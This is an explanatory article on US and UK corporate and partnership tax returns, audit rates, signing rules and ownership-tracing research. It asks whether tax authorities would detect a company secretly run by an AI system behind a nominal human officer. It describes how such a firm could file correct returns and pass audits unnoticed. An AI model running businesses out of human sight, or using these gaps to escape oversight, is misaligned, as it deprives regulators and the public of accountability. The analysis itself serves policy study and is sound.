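# Corporate tax audits and what tax returns reveal about who runs a company

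## What is a business tax return, and what is an audit?

A business tax return is a form on which a firm reports its income and expenses for the year to the tax authority and calculates the tax it owes. In an audit, or examination, the authority checks the return against the firm's own records. Nearly every company has to file a return, whoever runs it. Some people conclude from this that the tax authority would discover if an artificial intelligence (AI) system were running a company.

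In the United States, the first half of that claim is sound. Whether the second half follows depends on what happens to a return after it is filed, and very little happens to most returns.

An AI-run firm is a registered business in which an AI system makes the decisions, whoever is named on its documents. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, describes an extreme case in *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?*, in which somebody asks an open-source AI to make money and the AI decides by itself to set up companies and control them. The person who made the request may own no part of those companies. *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees*, from the Swiss business school IMD, calls a firm with no people in it an "algorithmic corporation". But an AI-run firm can also have human shareholders, human staff and a nominal officer, who holds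 an office and signs documents but does not make the decisions.

If an AI system ran a company, the company would still be the taxpayer. TechRadar's *Can we tax the robots?* points out that taxpayers must be legal persons. A company can own property and file a return, which an AI system cannot do. The company would therefore file under its own name, on the same form as any other company.

"Notice" is the slippery word in the claim. It could mean any of these:

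1. The authority notices that the firm exists.
2. The authority notices that the firm's tax is wrong.
3. The authority notices that no human makes the firm's decisions.

Because companies must file tax returns, the tax authority would know that an AI-run firm exists. Some people expect the authority to discover also that no human makes the firm's decisions, but the filing requirement doesn't show that it would. An auditor can correct a firm's tax without learning who made its decisions, and if the firm pays the right tax, the auditor has nothing to correct, however strange its management.

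### Which firms file which return

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, uses different forms for different kinds of business. The forms differ mainly in who pays the income tax.

A C corporation files its own tax return, Form 1120. According to the IRS's *Forming a corporation*, the company pays tax on the profit it earns, and its shareholders pay tax again when they receive that profit as dividends.

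An S corporation is a corporation that meets certain requirements and has elected to have its shareholders pay the tax on its income instead. It files Form 1120-S. A partnership is an unincorporated business that two or more persons carry on together, and it files Form 1065. Both are pass-throughs, meaning that the firm reports its income, but the owners generally include that income on their own tax returns. Each owner receives a Schedule K-1, a form showing that owner's share, as the IRS's *Topic no. 407, Business income* explains.

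A limited liability company, or LLC, is formed under state law and has no federal income tax category of its own. By default, the IRS treats an LLC with two or more owners as a partnership and an LLC with one owner as part of that owner. If the single owner is an individual, the LLC's income and expenses go on a schedule attached to the owner's personal return. Either kind of LLC can elect to be taxed as a corporation.

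| Business | Return | Who generally pays the income tax | Returns filed, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C corporation | Form 1120 | The company, then shareholders on dividends | 2,350,205 |
| S corporation | Form 1120-S | The shareholders | 6,154,614 |
| Partnership | Form 1065 | The partners | 5,215,815 |
| LLC with several owners (default) | Form 1065 | The owners | Part of the partnership count |
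| LLC with one individual owner (default) | Schedule C of the owner's Form 1040 | The owner | No separate count |

The counts come from the IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026), the agency's annual statistical report, and cover the US government's fiscal year from October 2024 to September 2025. The C corporation row also includes some less common filers, such as foreign corporations, mutual funds and homeowner associations. Pass-throughs filed about 83% of the 13.7 million returns in the three counts, so a discussion of C corporations alone would miss most American firms.

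A domestic corporation must file a tax return even if it has no taxable income, unless it belongs to an exempt category, according to the IRS. A domestic partnership must file for any year in which it has gross income or anything to claim as a deduction or credit. A foreign corporation that does business in the United States generally must file Form 1120-F, even if that business brings in no income from American sources.

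As an exception to pass-through taxation, a partnership itself may have to pay the missing tax if an IRS audit finds that it reported too little income. According to White & Case's *Partnership Tax Audits for Dummies* (2025), the partnership pays this "imputed underpayment", with interest, in the year when the audit becomes final. Under the older rules, the adjustment applied to the tax year that the IRS had reviewed.

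### Self-assessment

Under self-assessment, a company adds up its own income, subtracts its deductions, calculates its tax and files the result, rather than waiting for the IRS to send a bill. Americans sometimes hear that their tax system is "voluntary", and the IRS's *Anti-tax law evasion schemes* explains that the word refers to self-assessment. Filing is compulsory, and failure to file can bring fines or prison. The same page cites *Helvering v. Mitchell* (1938), in which the Supreme Court wrote that the government "relies primarily upon the disclosure by the taxpayer of the relevant facts".

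The IRS states in *Compliance presence* that it accepts most returns as filed. For most firms in most years, the government therefore relies on what the business reported.

The IRS does some checking without an audit. Banks, employers and customers send it information returns, which report money they have paid to someone else. The IRS received 4.5 billion of them in fiscal 2025. It compares them with the returns taxpayers file and writes to taxpayers when the amounts differ. It also uses them to find people who should have filed but did not, and in some cases it prepares a return for the non-filer from these reports and charges tax based on it.

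This matching is the best support for the part of the claim about a firm's existence, because a business that takes payments may leave traces in other people's paperwork even if it never files anything. The matching compares sums of money, so it can show that a taxpayer left out $40,000 of income, but not whether a person or a program decided to do the work that earned it.

### What happens in an audit

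The IRS defines an audit as a review of books, accounts and financial records to make sure that the information on the return is correct under the tax laws and that the amount of tax is right. Under this definition, an audit looks at who runs the firm only when an item on the return depends on it.

An audit always starts with a letter. In a mail audit, the IRS asks for more information about particular items, such as a deduction, and the taxpayer sends documents back. Otherwise an examiner interviews the taxpayer in person and goes through the records. The meeting may be at an IRS office (an office audit) or at the taxpayer's home, place of business or accountant's office (a field audit). If the taxpayer never replies, the IRS finishes the audit without them and sends a report with its proposed changes.

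The published totals give a misleading idea of how this goes for companies. The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal 2025 and did 81% of them by mail, but the great majority were audits of individuals. Business audits look quite different:

| Return audited | Audits closed, fiscal 2025 | In the field | By mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation (except S corporations) | 7,495 | 7,455 | 40 |
| S corporation | 4,465 | 4,265 | 200 |
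| Partnership | 3,141 | 2,751 | 390 |

In these figures, "field" covers in-person audits generally, though the IRS notes that some of them end up being done by correspondence. Still, a company under audit can usually expect questions from a human examiner, so the claim is more plausible than it would seem from the 81% figure.

An audit can end in three ways. If the taxpayer backs up every item under review, the IRS closes the case and leaves the return as it was, which is called a no-change audit. If the IRS proposes changes, the taxpayer can agree and sign the report, or disagree and go to a manager, mediation or an appeal. Under the ordinary rules, an AI-run firm with complete books and correct tax should get a no-change audit. The IRS would have examined the firm closely and confirmed its tax without necessarily finding out who ran it.

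Under *Internal Revenue Code § 6501*, the IRS normally has three years after a return is filed to assess more tax for that year. (An income tax return filed early counts as filed on the due date.) The limit becomes six years if the taxpayer left out income worth more than 25% of the gross income on the return. For a trading business, gross income here means total sales before subtracting the cost of the goods. If a firm reported $1 million of sales, the six-year limit would apply if it omitted $300,000 but not if it omitted $200,000.

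There is no time limit if the firm filed a fraudulent return with intent to evade tax, or filed no return. A return that the IRS prepares for a non-filer does not start the time limit either. The IRS and the taxpayer can also agree in writing to extend the period, though the taxpayer may refuse.

The IRS tries to audit returns soon after they are filed. It reports that most audits are of returns filed within the last two years, and that it usually goes back no more than six. It has three years to audit a complete and honest return, but there is no time limit if a firm never files.

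### How to read an audit rate

The audit rate, which the IRS calls coverage, is the share of returns that the agency audits. The calculation is simple:

audit rate = (audits closed + audits still open) ÷ returns filed for the same tax year

The tax year is the year that the return is about. For tax year 2021, corporations other than S corporations filed 1,557,525 returns on the count that the IRS uses for this purpose. By the end of September 2025 the agency had closed audits of 4,929 of them and had another 1,325 under way. That makes 6,254 audits, or 0.4%. (The number of returns is well below the 2.35 million in the table of filings. The two counts come from different sources, and the larger one includes forms, such as those of mutual funds, that the IRS puts in another row of its audit table.)

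Before its fiscal 2019 report, the IRS calculated audit rates differently, dividing the audits it closed in a fiscal year by the returns it received in the previous calendar year. The IRS's *Examination coverage and recommended additional tax after examination* explains that this method relied on most audits closing soon after the return came in. That stopped being true, partly because annual returns rose from 230.4 million to 253.0 million between fiscal 2010 and fiscal 2019, while the number of revenue agents, who carry out many field audits, fell from 13,879 to 8,526. To compare an audit rate from a 2015 news story with one from 2026, a reader needs to know which method produced each.

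Under the current method, the audit rate for a recent tax year is incomplete because new audits can begin for at least three years after filing, as the IRS (2023) stressed in a statement about an earlier edition of the same statistics. Firms filed most of their tax year 2023 returns during 2024. As of September 2025, the corporate audit rate for that tax year was 0.1%, with 584 audits closed and 1,719 open out of 1,575,851 returns. That rate can still rise, so the difference from the 0.4% for tax year 2021 does not show that audits have collapsed.

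The audit rate reported for a tax year can rise substantially from one edition to the next. For individuals with incomes between $1 million and $5 million, NCBarBlog's *Federal Income Tax Update* (2025) reports an audit rate of 1.1% for tax year 2022, as of September 2024. A year later, the IRS put the rate for the same group and tax year at 1.9%. Tax year 2021 is the safest recent year to quote because it is the latest in the current figures for which the normal three-year period has passed.

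No-change audits distort the figures for recent years in the other direction. They tend to close faster than audits that lead to a dispute over money, so they make up a larger share of the first audits to close. Of the corporate audits closed so far for tax year 2022, 50% ended with no change, compared with 37% for tax year 2021. The IRS warns that the share for recent years may fall as the slower audits close.

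## What do corporate and partnership returns record?

If the IRS never audits a firm, most of what it knows about the firm comes from the firm's return and information returns from third parties. The return mostly lists amounts of money. Few of its entries depend on who makes the decisions or does the work, and an AI-run firm could stand out only in those.

### Form 1120 from top to bottom

A C corporation starts Form 1120 with its name, address, date of incorporation, total assets and employer identification number (EIN), which the IRS uses to tell businesses apart. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 1120* (2026), the address must be the company's principal office. A company that incorporated in Delaware but works from Little Rock, Arkansas, enters its Little Rock address, not the address of the registered agent who accepts legal papers for it in Delaware. But if an accountant or lawyer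 receives the company's mail, the company enters that person's address, so a letter from the IRS may reach only the accountant or lawyer.

The company also enters a six-digit code for the activity that brings in the largest share of its receipts. The codes classify what a firm sells, so an online shop that mainly sells medicines enters 456110, for pharmacies and drug retailers, whether a pharmacist or an AI system chooses the stock.

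The company then calculates its profit. It enters its gross receipts, subtracts refunds and the cost of the goods it sold, and adds other income such as interest and rent. It subtracts its deductions from this total. Officers' pay, other wages, repairs, rent, advertising and several other costs each have their own line. Costs without their own line, such as lawyers' fees, insurance and utilities, go on line 26, "other deductions", and the company attaches a statement that lists them by type and amount. Cloud computing and AI services would normally go there too, unless they count as part of the cost of the goods sold. Finally, the company subtracts any losses it can carry over from earlier years to get its taxable income, and the basic tax is 21% of that.

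The line for charitable contributions is one of the few places where the return records a decision. A company that uses accrual accounting, which counts costs when they fall due rather than when cash moves, can deduct on its 2025 return a gift it pays in early 2026, provided that its board authorized the gift during 2025. The company must attach a declaration that the board adopted a resolution authorizing the gift, with the date. The declaration would still be true if an AI system had picked the charity and drafted the resolution, and the directors had then voted for it.

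Schedule K, headed "Other Information", has 31 numbered items covering the company's accounting method, its owners, any group it belongs to, and whether it made payments that call for information returns. The 2025 form has no question about who makes the company's decisions or about AI. The IRS could add a question about AI, since every corporation already has to tick "Yes" or "No" on whether it received or sold digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, during the year. The IRS would still have only the company's word, but an officer who knowingly ticked the wrong box would be lying under penalty of perjury.

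Schedule L is a balance sheet that lists the company's assets, debts and shareholders' equity at the start and end of the year. It has separate lines for loans between the company and its shareholders. Schedule M-1 lists the differences between the profit in the company's books and its taxable income. A company may skip both schedules if its receipts and its assets are each below $250,000.

Form 1120 has no line for the number of employees. Employers report that on their quarterly payroll return, Form 941.

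Larger and foreign-owned companies have to attach more:

| Company | Attachment | What the company reports there |
|---|---|---|
| Total receipts of $500,000 or more | Form 1125-E | Pay of each officer |
| Total assets of $10 million or more | Schedule M-3 | A fuller comparison of book profit and taxable income |
| Total assets of $10 million or more, with audited accounts and tax positions it is unsure of | Schedule UTP | The uncertain positions |
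| A foreign owner with 25% or more, and certain dealings with related parties | Form 5472 | Those dealings |
| Gross receipts of $500 million or more in any of the last three years | Form 8991 | The calculation of a minimum tax aimed at payments to foreign affiliates |
| US parent of a multinational group with revenue of $850 million or more | Form 8975 | Revenue, profit, tax and employee numbers, country by country |

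If the single owner of an LLC is foreign, the LLC may have to file a return when it otherwise would not. It files a mostly blank Form 1120 and attaches Form 5472 to report its dealings with its owner to the IRS.

### The pass-through returns

The first page of Form 1120-S, the S corporation return, is much like that of Form 1120. It lists receipts, officers' pay, wages and other deductions. Because every shareholder gets a Schedule K-1, the IRS also receives a complete list of the company's registered shareholders, which it does not get from a C corporation.

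An S corporation must also disclose whether any shareholder was a nominee, someone who holds shares on another person's behalf. This is of limited use for spotting an AI-run firm, because the question doesn't cover a nominal officer who owns no shares.

A partnership enters its main activity and product, business code, EIN, starting date and total assets at the top of Form 1065, the IRS's *U.S. Return of Partnership Income* (2024). The 2025 version is mostly unchanged, according to the IRS's *Treasury releases new partnership tax form instructions; agency welcomes feedback* (2026). The form has separate lines for wages paid to people who are not partners and for "guaranteed payments", which partners receive for their work or capital regardless of profit. It has no line for officers' pay.

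A partnership sends the IRS a copy of each partner's Schedule K-1, according to the draft partners' instructions in the IRS's *U. S. Business Income Tax Return* (2025).

### Entries that come near to control

None of these forms has a box for the firm's Controller, meaning whoever actually makes its main decisions, but several entries are about people who might be the Controller.

A corporation enters its officers' total pay on line 12 of Form 1120. If its total receipts are below $500,000, it reports only that total. If they are $500,000 or more, it also lists its officers on Form 1125-E, with each one's name, social security number, pay, percentage of the stock, and "percent of time devoted to business".

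The time column is the most interesting entry on the corporate return for working out who runs a company. An honest nominal officer who spends a few hours a year signing documents would have to enter a very small number. But an officer of five related companies might also enter a small number for each, and leave the daily running of all five to managers who are not officers. A large number is also weak evidence that an officer runs the company, because the officer could work there full time carrying out an AI system's decisions.

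**Voting stock.** A C corporation must name on Schedule G any individual or organization that directly owns at least 20% of its voting power, or that owns at least 50% when direct and indirect ownership are combined. Indirect ownership can include stock that close relatives own. Six unrelated investors with equal shares would not be listed, because each would hold less than 17%. If a foreign person owns 25% or more, the company also reports the percentage and the owner's country.

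Schedule G shows who holds large blocks of votes. Those votes usually carry the power to choose the directors, which is a kind of control, but a shareholder can hold all of them and leave every decision to someone or something else. The Controller may also own no stock, as in Knobel's example of an AI that sets up companies by itself. If the listed holder is another company or a partnership, finding the people behind it requires further records.

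A company ticks the personal service corporation box near the top of Form 1120 if its main activity is a field such as law, engineering or consulting and the employees who own its stock do a substantial part of the work. The right answer therefore depends on work done by humans. An AI-run consulting company with no working owners would leave the box blank, but so would an ordinary consulting company whose owners leave the work to their staff.

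**General or limited partner.** On each Schedule K-1, the partnership marks the partner as a "general partner or LLC member-manager" or as a "limited partner or other LLC member". The IRS's *Instructions for Form 1065* (2026) define general and limited partners by their liability for the partnership's debts, not by whether they run it. A general partner is personally liable for what the partnership owes, while a limited partner can lose only what that partner has contributed or must contribute. General partners do usually manage limited partnerships, but a general partner is often itself a company, and then a reader has to identify that company's officers to learn who runs the partnership.

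The "member-manager" half of the label comes closer to identifying who runs the company. A Treasury regulation under the pre-2018 audit rules defined a member-manager as an owner who, alone or with others, had continuing, exclusive authority to make the business's management decisions. If an LLC had not chosen any managers, every owner counted as a member-manager. An owner can have this authority without making the decisions, and keeps it even after handing all of them to an AI system.

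**Active or passive partners.** Form 1065 also has a table in which the partnership divides its income by type of partner. To the best of its knowledge, the partnership classifies individual partners as "active" or "passive" depending on how much they take part in the business. If an AI system ran everything and no partner took part, an accurate return would list all the individual partners as "passive". The return of an investment partnership that leaves everything to an outside management company would look the same. The legal tests of a partner's role matter more for determining the tax that partners owe than for identifying the manager.

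**The partnership representative.** A partnership must name a representative to deal with the IRS in an audit unless it has validly opted out of the central audit rules (IRS, 2025). According to The Tax Adviser's *Signing partnerships' returns and other tax documents* (2025), only the representative can act for the partnership under those rules, can bind every partner to a settlement with the IRS, and keeps this authority even if the partnership agreement forbids it.

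That power covers only the audit process. The representative must have a substantial presence in the United States but need not be a partner, and often isn't one. If the firm appoints an entity, it must also name an individual to act on the entity's behalf. The entry identifies the person the IRS should deal with. That person may be an outside accountant who has never made a business decision for the firm.

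In January 2025, IRS lawyers considered a partnership that had agreed four times to give the agency more time to adjust its 2018 and 2019 returns. Somebody other than the designated individual had signed the agreements. The lawyers concluded that all four were invalid, regardless of whether the signer was actually running the partnership, so the time limit had already passed and the IRS could make no adjustments.

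### Who may sign

Section 6062 of the Internal Revenue Code requires a corporation's president, vice president, treasurer, assistant treasurer, chief accounting officer or another authorized officer to sign its return. This includes S corporations. The list does not mention the chief executive, who would have to sign as one of the "other" officers. If a receiver or trustee has taken charge of the company, that person signs instead.

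The officer who signs the return declares, under penalties of perjury, that they have examined it and that "to the best of my knowledge and belief, it is true, correct, and complete". The declaration is about the return, so an officer who reads the return carefully and believes the figures can sign truthfully without having made any decisions for the company that year. An officer who signs without reading it makes a false declaration even if every figure is right, because the declaration includes having examined the return. The IRS's *Chief Counsel Advice 201425011* (2014), a legal opinion by the agency's lawyers, gives the penalty for false statements on a return as a fine of up to $100,000 and up to three years in prison.

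An individual's name on a corporate return is legally prima facie evidence (proof that stands unless somebody rebuts it) that the individual signed it and had authority to sign for the corporation. Because of these presumptions, the IRS doesn't have to check the authority of everyone who signs, which would be impractical with millions of returns. It also has no routine reason to find out what a signing officer does the rest of the year.

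Partnerships have a looser rule. Section 6063 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Signing of partnership returns*, allows any partner to sign. If that partner is a company, someone authorized to act for it signs. Before 2017, the IRS's instructions required the signature of a general partner or an LLC member-manager, so the signer had either a management role or personal liability for the debts. According to The Tax Adviser, the IRS now appears to follow the wording of the law, so even a limited partner with a tiny share can sign.

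A partner must sign a partnership return. IRS lawyers have concluded that a return is invalid if the preparer signs on the partner's line, and that a partnership agreement cannot give a non-partner the right to sign. An invalid return does not start the usual three-year limit on adjustments. By the same reasoning, if an AI system signed a partnership's return in its own name, the return would be invalid, and the IRS could make adjustments for that year at any time.

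Software can legitimately be used to sign returns. The law provides for electronic signatures, and a corporation that files ten or more returns of any type in a year must generally file Form 1120 electronically. Paid preparers may sign by rubber stamp, mechanical device or computer program. In each case, the signature is still that of a person, who is responsible for it.

**The paid preparer's signature** is separate from the officer's. A paid preparer generally has to sign the return and give an identification number. If an employee prepares the return, or someone does it for free, the preparer section stays blank. A blank section is therefore normal and is not evidence that an AI system filled in the form.

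A completed paid preparer section shows that an outsider had some contact with the company and its figures. The preparer may know who answers questions about the business, but the preparer's declaration covers only the return and is based on what the preparer knows. The IRS estimates that a small corporation spends an average of $3,900 out of pocket on its return, including preparers' fees and software. The company can also tick a box that lets the IRS call the preparer with questions while processing the return, so the IRS may sort out a missing figure without speaking to an officer.

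### Two companies with the same numbers

One investor owns all the stock of two hypothetical C corporations, A and B, and takes no part in running either. Each company has one officer and no other employees, and spends heavily on cloud and AI services. The officer makes all the decisions at A, but at B an AI system makes them and the officer only signs.

Assume that all the costs other than officers' pay go on line 26. The returns would look like this:

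| Entry | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Gross receipts (line 1a) | $2,400,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Officers' pay (line 12) | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Other wages (line 13) | $0 | $0 |
| Cloud and AI services (line 26 statement) | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Contractors (line 26 statement) | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Professional fees (line 26 statement) | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Other costs (line 26 statement) | $250,000 | $250,000 |
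| Total deductions (line 27) | $1,400,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Taxable income (line 30) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Tax at 21% (line 31) | $210,000 | $210,000 |
| Owner on Schedule G | The investor, 100% | The investor, 100% |
| Officer's time on Form 1125-E | Perhaps 100% | Perhaps 2% |
| Signature | The officer | The officer |

All the dollar amounts match. The cloud and AI bill is a large share of receipts, 37.5%, but it is the same for A and B. A might be buying AI services to resell in its own product, while B is paying partly for its manager, and "Cloud and AI services, $900,000" accurately describes both expenses.

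Only the officer's time differs, and only because the example assumes that both officers report it honestly. A careful reader of B's return might wonder who runs a business with $2.4 million of receipts if its sole officer spends 2% of a working year on it and it has no other employees. The obvious answer would be the contractors, and nothing on the return rules them out.

Now suppose that neither officer takes any pay. Each company loses a $60,000 deduction, so its taxable income rises to $1,060,000 and its tax rises by $12,600 to $222,600. The dollar amounts on the two returns still match. (The example ignores the employer's payroll tax that each company would save.)

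If only B's officer is unpaid, the returns do differ in dollar amounts, on line 12 and on the totals that depend on it. This would be weak evidence about management, because many people run a company without a salary. An owner may prefer dividends, and the officer of a subsidiary may be on the parent's payroll. Meanwhile, a nominal officer who earns $60,000 looks like a modestly paid manager. With its officer unpaid, B might also have little or nothing to report on Form 1125-E, which itemizes the deduction for officers' pay, so the IRS might not learn the percentage of time its officer devotes to the business either.

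### The UK company return

A company in the United Kingdom reports its name, registration number, turnover, profits, reliefs and tax on Form CT600, which it files with HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. As in the United States, the form has no box for who makes the decisions. The signing rule is looser than section 6062. Under the Taxes Management Act 1970, a company acts through its "proper officer", normally the company secretary, or through anyone else who has its express, implied or apparent authority. Whoever makes the declaration on the form gives their name and status, such as director.

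Some companies name more people on extra pages. For instance, if a company controlled by a few people has lent money to its shareholders, it generally lists the borrowers on a supplement called CT600A.

HMRC gets more information about people from the accounts that a company must attach to its return. Under the Companies Act 2006, the notes to the accounts give the average number of employees during the year, and a director signs the balance sheet on behalf of the board. All but the smallest companies, known as micro-entities, must also prepare a directors' report that names everyone who was a director during the year. At least one director must be human, so an AI-run firm that complied with UK law could name a person as a director.

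If A and B were British, their accounts would still look alike. Each would name its director and report an average of one employee if the director had an employment contract, or none otherwise. Contractors do not count as employees. A turnover in the millions with no employees stands out, and it is easier to see in British accounts than on Form 1120, where a reader has to infer the lack of employees from the wage lines. But a company that collects rent or patent royalties can also have a large turnover and no staff.

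UK companies also file a version of their accounts at Companies House, the public register, where anyone can look up the number of employees and the directors' names. US tax returns are generally confidential, so a journalist or researcher who suspected that an AI system was running B could not normally see its Form 1120.

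## Can tax records show who controls a business?

Some economists can see tax returns with the names removed and the taxpayer numbers masked. Three teams have used this access to link millions of American businesses to their owners. They weren't looking for AI-run firms. But they had far more records than an auditor who opens one return, so their results give a fair idea of how much a full set of tax records can reveal about the people behind a business.

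### Tracing income to owners

Each partnership sends the IRS a Schedule K-1 for every partner. *Business in the United States* (Cooper, McClelland and colleagues, 2016) used nearly all the partnership returns for tax year 2011, a total of 3.6 million returns and 25.5 million K-1s.

To measure how much tax people paid on partnership income, researchers had to find those people. A partnership must allocate every dollar of its income to a partner. If that partner is itself a partnership, it must allocate the dollar again, and so on until the dollar reaches a person, corporation, charity or other owner that is not a partnership.

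The team took the taxpayer number on each K-1 and looked for a tax return with the same number. Individuals made up 73.9% of partners but received only 31.5% of the income. Another 26.3% of the income went to other partnerships, which the team had to trace further. The team could not classify the 9.5% of partners who had no matching return. These partners received 20% of the income, not counting what went to other partnerships.

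To follow the chains, the team began with the 85% of partnerships that had no other partnership as a partner. Once they had dealt with those, they could work out the partnerships one tier away, then the next tier, and so on. The first few rounds cleared most of the backlog:

| Round | Partnerships still unsolved | Income still unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 503,943 | $513 billion |
| 1 | 187,197 | $392 billion |
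| 2 | 93,684 | $329 billion |
| 5 | 36,338 | $247 billion |
| 10 | 23,757 | $207 billion |
| 22 | 22,417 | $203 billion |

After round 22, no more partnerships could be solved because the remaining ones were involved in circular ownership. Suppose partnership D owns part of E, E owns part of F, and F owns part of D. Some of D's income goes to F, some of F's goes to E, and some of E's comes back to D, so there is no partnership to start from. Fewer than 1% of partnerships were in this unsolved group, but they issued nearly 40% of all K-1s.

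About half of the $203 billion was income that these partnerships owed to other partnerships. The other $100 billion went to final owners, and it made up 15% of all the partnership income that final owners received. Together, the unclassifiable partners and the circular partnerships accounted for $200 billion, or 30% of the total. (The two shares add up to more than 30% because some income belongs to both groups.)

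Some of the 30% of partnership income that Cooper and colleagues could not fully trace does have known owners. The final owners of a circular partnership still get K-1s, and the team estimated that they paid tax at an average rate of 8.8%, but it could not work out which partnership had originally earned the money. For most of the unclassifiable partners, the K-1 showed where the money came from, but the team could not tell what kind of taxpayer had received it. They suspected that most of it went to corporations. An IRS examiner interested in one of these partners could write and ask, which the economists could not do.

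C corporations are harder to trace because they don't issue K-1s. They do name their largest voting shareholders, but Cooper and colleagues found no way to match these corporations comprehensively to their owners. The researchers instead used the dividends that households reported, which they call an imperfect proxy. They therefore could not have traced Companies A and B, the two hypothetical C corporations with matching returns, to their owners.

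Most partnerships have a much simpler ownership structure than the circular ones. Hess, Black and colleagues (2025), in *The Spiderweb of Partnership Tax Structures*, drew a network for each partnership in the returns for 2013 to 2015, with a dot for every partnership and owner and a line for every K-1. Their sample had 7.4 million observations, one for each year a partnership filed. In 80% of them, individuals owned the partnership directly, and there were usually just two owners. They called these partnerships simple and the other 20% complex.

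The 80% figure for the simple share is probably too high. The team had to drop about 2.2 million observations, mainly because some networks had more than a million nodes and nobody could untangle them without knowing the taxpayers' identities. If all of the dropped observations were complex, the simple share would be about 61%.

Even 61% is a majority, which matters for AI-run firms. If two people set up an LLC, let an AI system run it and filed correctly, the IRS would have both owners' names and taxpayer numbers from the first year, without needing an algorithm to find them. A complicated ownership structure would be weak evidence that an AI system was in charge, because complex partnerships are especially common in finance and insurance, and tend to be larger and have more investment income.

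### What auditors got out of complex partnerships

Hess and colleagues also looked at 16,699 audits of partnerships in their sample. They gave each partnership a complexity score based on features such as the number of owners of each type, the length of the longest ownership chain and whether the structure included circular ownership. About half of the audits led to an assessment of more tax. When the score was one standard deviation higher, the chance of an assessment was about 2 percentage points lower, a 4% relative drop. But among the audits that led to one, the amount assessed was about $56,700 higher.

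The time examiners spent may help explain this odd combination. Audits of simple partnerships most often took around 33 hours. Audits of complex partnerships also peaked there, but had another peak at about four hours, and many of those short audits ended with no change. A larger share of complex audits than simple ones ran past 200 hours, and the long audits were more likely to produce large assessments. It looks as if examiners either stopped early on a complex case, because they gave up or saw that it was fine, or investigated at length and found a lot. These patterns are not causal evidence.

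They also tested whether wealthy owners or expert tax preparers were outsmarting the IRS, and found little evidence of this. The link between complexity and fewer assessments appeared mainly in partnerships without a high-income partner or a large preparer, though the group with large preparers was small.

Rebecca Lester, a co-author of the study, still suspects that tax planning plays a part. In *Mapping the maze where the IRS could find billions in unpaid taxes*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, she says she finds it hard to imagine that people build these webs for purely legal reasons. The study lists other possible motives, such as protection from liability and the needs of the business.

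IRS examiners proposed about $20 of extra tax for each dollar spent auditing complex partnerships, compared with $10 for simple ones. That is a good reason to audit more of the complex ones. But the study measured only hours and dollars, so it is little help in judging whether the examiners learned who ran the businesses. An examiner who spent four hours on an audit would have had little time to find out.

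### Inferring what an owner does

Identifying a firm's owner does not show whether the owner works there. Pass-through owners do report whether they take a material part in the business, and nearly all of the richest say they do. *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2019) found that only 7% of pass-through owners in the top 0.1% by income reported that all their pass-through income was passive. But the paper notes that owners have a tax incentive to call themselves active, so it does not base its argument on these reports.

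Researchers looked at what happened to firms that lost an owner. They linked 11 million S corporations and partnerships to their owners for 2001 to 2014, then used Social Security records to find owners who had died. They kept cases where the owner was under 65, held at least 20% of the firm and had earned more than $1 million in the year before death, which left 765 firms. They compared these with 64,612 similar firms whose owners had not died, matching them by industry, sales, legal form, and the owner's age and income.

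In the years before the death, profits in the two groups moved together. Afterward, profits at the firms that had lost an owner fell by 82% relative to the others and stayed down. Many of these firms closed. Within four years, 41% had stopped filing returns, compared with 17% of the comparison group. The researchers tried not to count a firm as closed if it had only reorganized. They assumed that a business had carried on if more than half of its workers turned up together at another employer.

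Deaths are rare, so the researchers also studied retirements. Tax forms don't record when an owner retires, so they inferred it from wages. They counted an owner as retired when a firm had paid wages to at least one owner for four years in a row and then paid none to any owner for two years. In 5,312 firms that fitted this pattern, profits fell by 83%. Averaging over several groups of high earners, they concluded that about three-quarters of the profits came from the owners themselves rather than from the firms' capital.

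This clever work is probably the closest anyone has come to reading an owner's role from tax data, but it doesn't identify the Controller. Smith and colleagues count everything that leaves with the owner as the owner's contribution, including reputation and personal contacts. The test would attribute a large contribution to a dentist whose patients leave with them, even if a practice manager made all the business decisions. Smith and colleagues also presume that hired managers took over when owners retired. A hired manager's salary reduces profit, so some of the 83% may be the cost of replacing the owner.

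Suppose an AI system ran an S corporation whose only human owner did no work there. If the owner died and the heirs left the AI system in place, profits might not fall at all. But that probably wouldn't reveal who ran the firm, because profits would also hold steady at a firm that collects rent on a warehouse, or at one whose owner had handed the work to good staff years earlier. The 82% is also an average, and some firms must have done much better. And the test only works after an owner has left, which could take many years.

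Tax records list the owners of a pass-through business, though a long chain of ownership can make them hard to trace. The records contain little about each person's role in running the firm. The best available method estimates that role for groups of firms, years later.

### Asking companies who controls them

An obvious remedy is to make companies name their controllers. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, considered how this would apply to AI in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), which argues that governments, especially in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they register, and so cannot tell which ones have no human controller.

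LoPucki thought the best available method was to make every company disclose its beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own and control it. An AI-run firm would then have to admit that no human controlled it or lie by naming one. Investigators could question the person named. Investigators whom LoPucki cites say that front men in ordinary criminal cases usually confess quite easily when confronted.

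Tax records support LoPucki's pessimism about control, but they show ownership better than the company registers LoPucki had in mind, at least for pass-throughs. LoPucki also worried that a firm could escape a strict disclosure rule by moving its registration to another country. It is harder to avoid tax filing this way, because a foreign corporation that does business in the United States generally has to file a US return.

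But LoPucki's method depends on forcing a nominal officer to lie. A nominal officer can sign a tax return truthfully, and so would have no lie to confess.

The law has changed since LoPucki wrote, though the change has been partly reversed. By 2018, Congress had considered a disclosure law for a decade without passing one. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, required many smaller companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, which individuals owned at least 25% of the company or had "substantial control" over it. The law also let Treasury staff use the reports for tax administration. Reporting began in January 2024. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report.

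For a typical American firm, that exemption restored much of the gap LoPucki had described. Even without the exemption, the reports might not have closed the gap. FinCEN's rule treated every senior officer as having substantial control, so an AI-run firm could have truthfully named its nominal president.

Since 2016, the United Kingdom has required companies to list on a public register the people who have significant control over them. In November 2025, it began requiring identity checks for those people and for directors. The checks make it harder to invent a director, but they don't show whether a real director makes any decisions.

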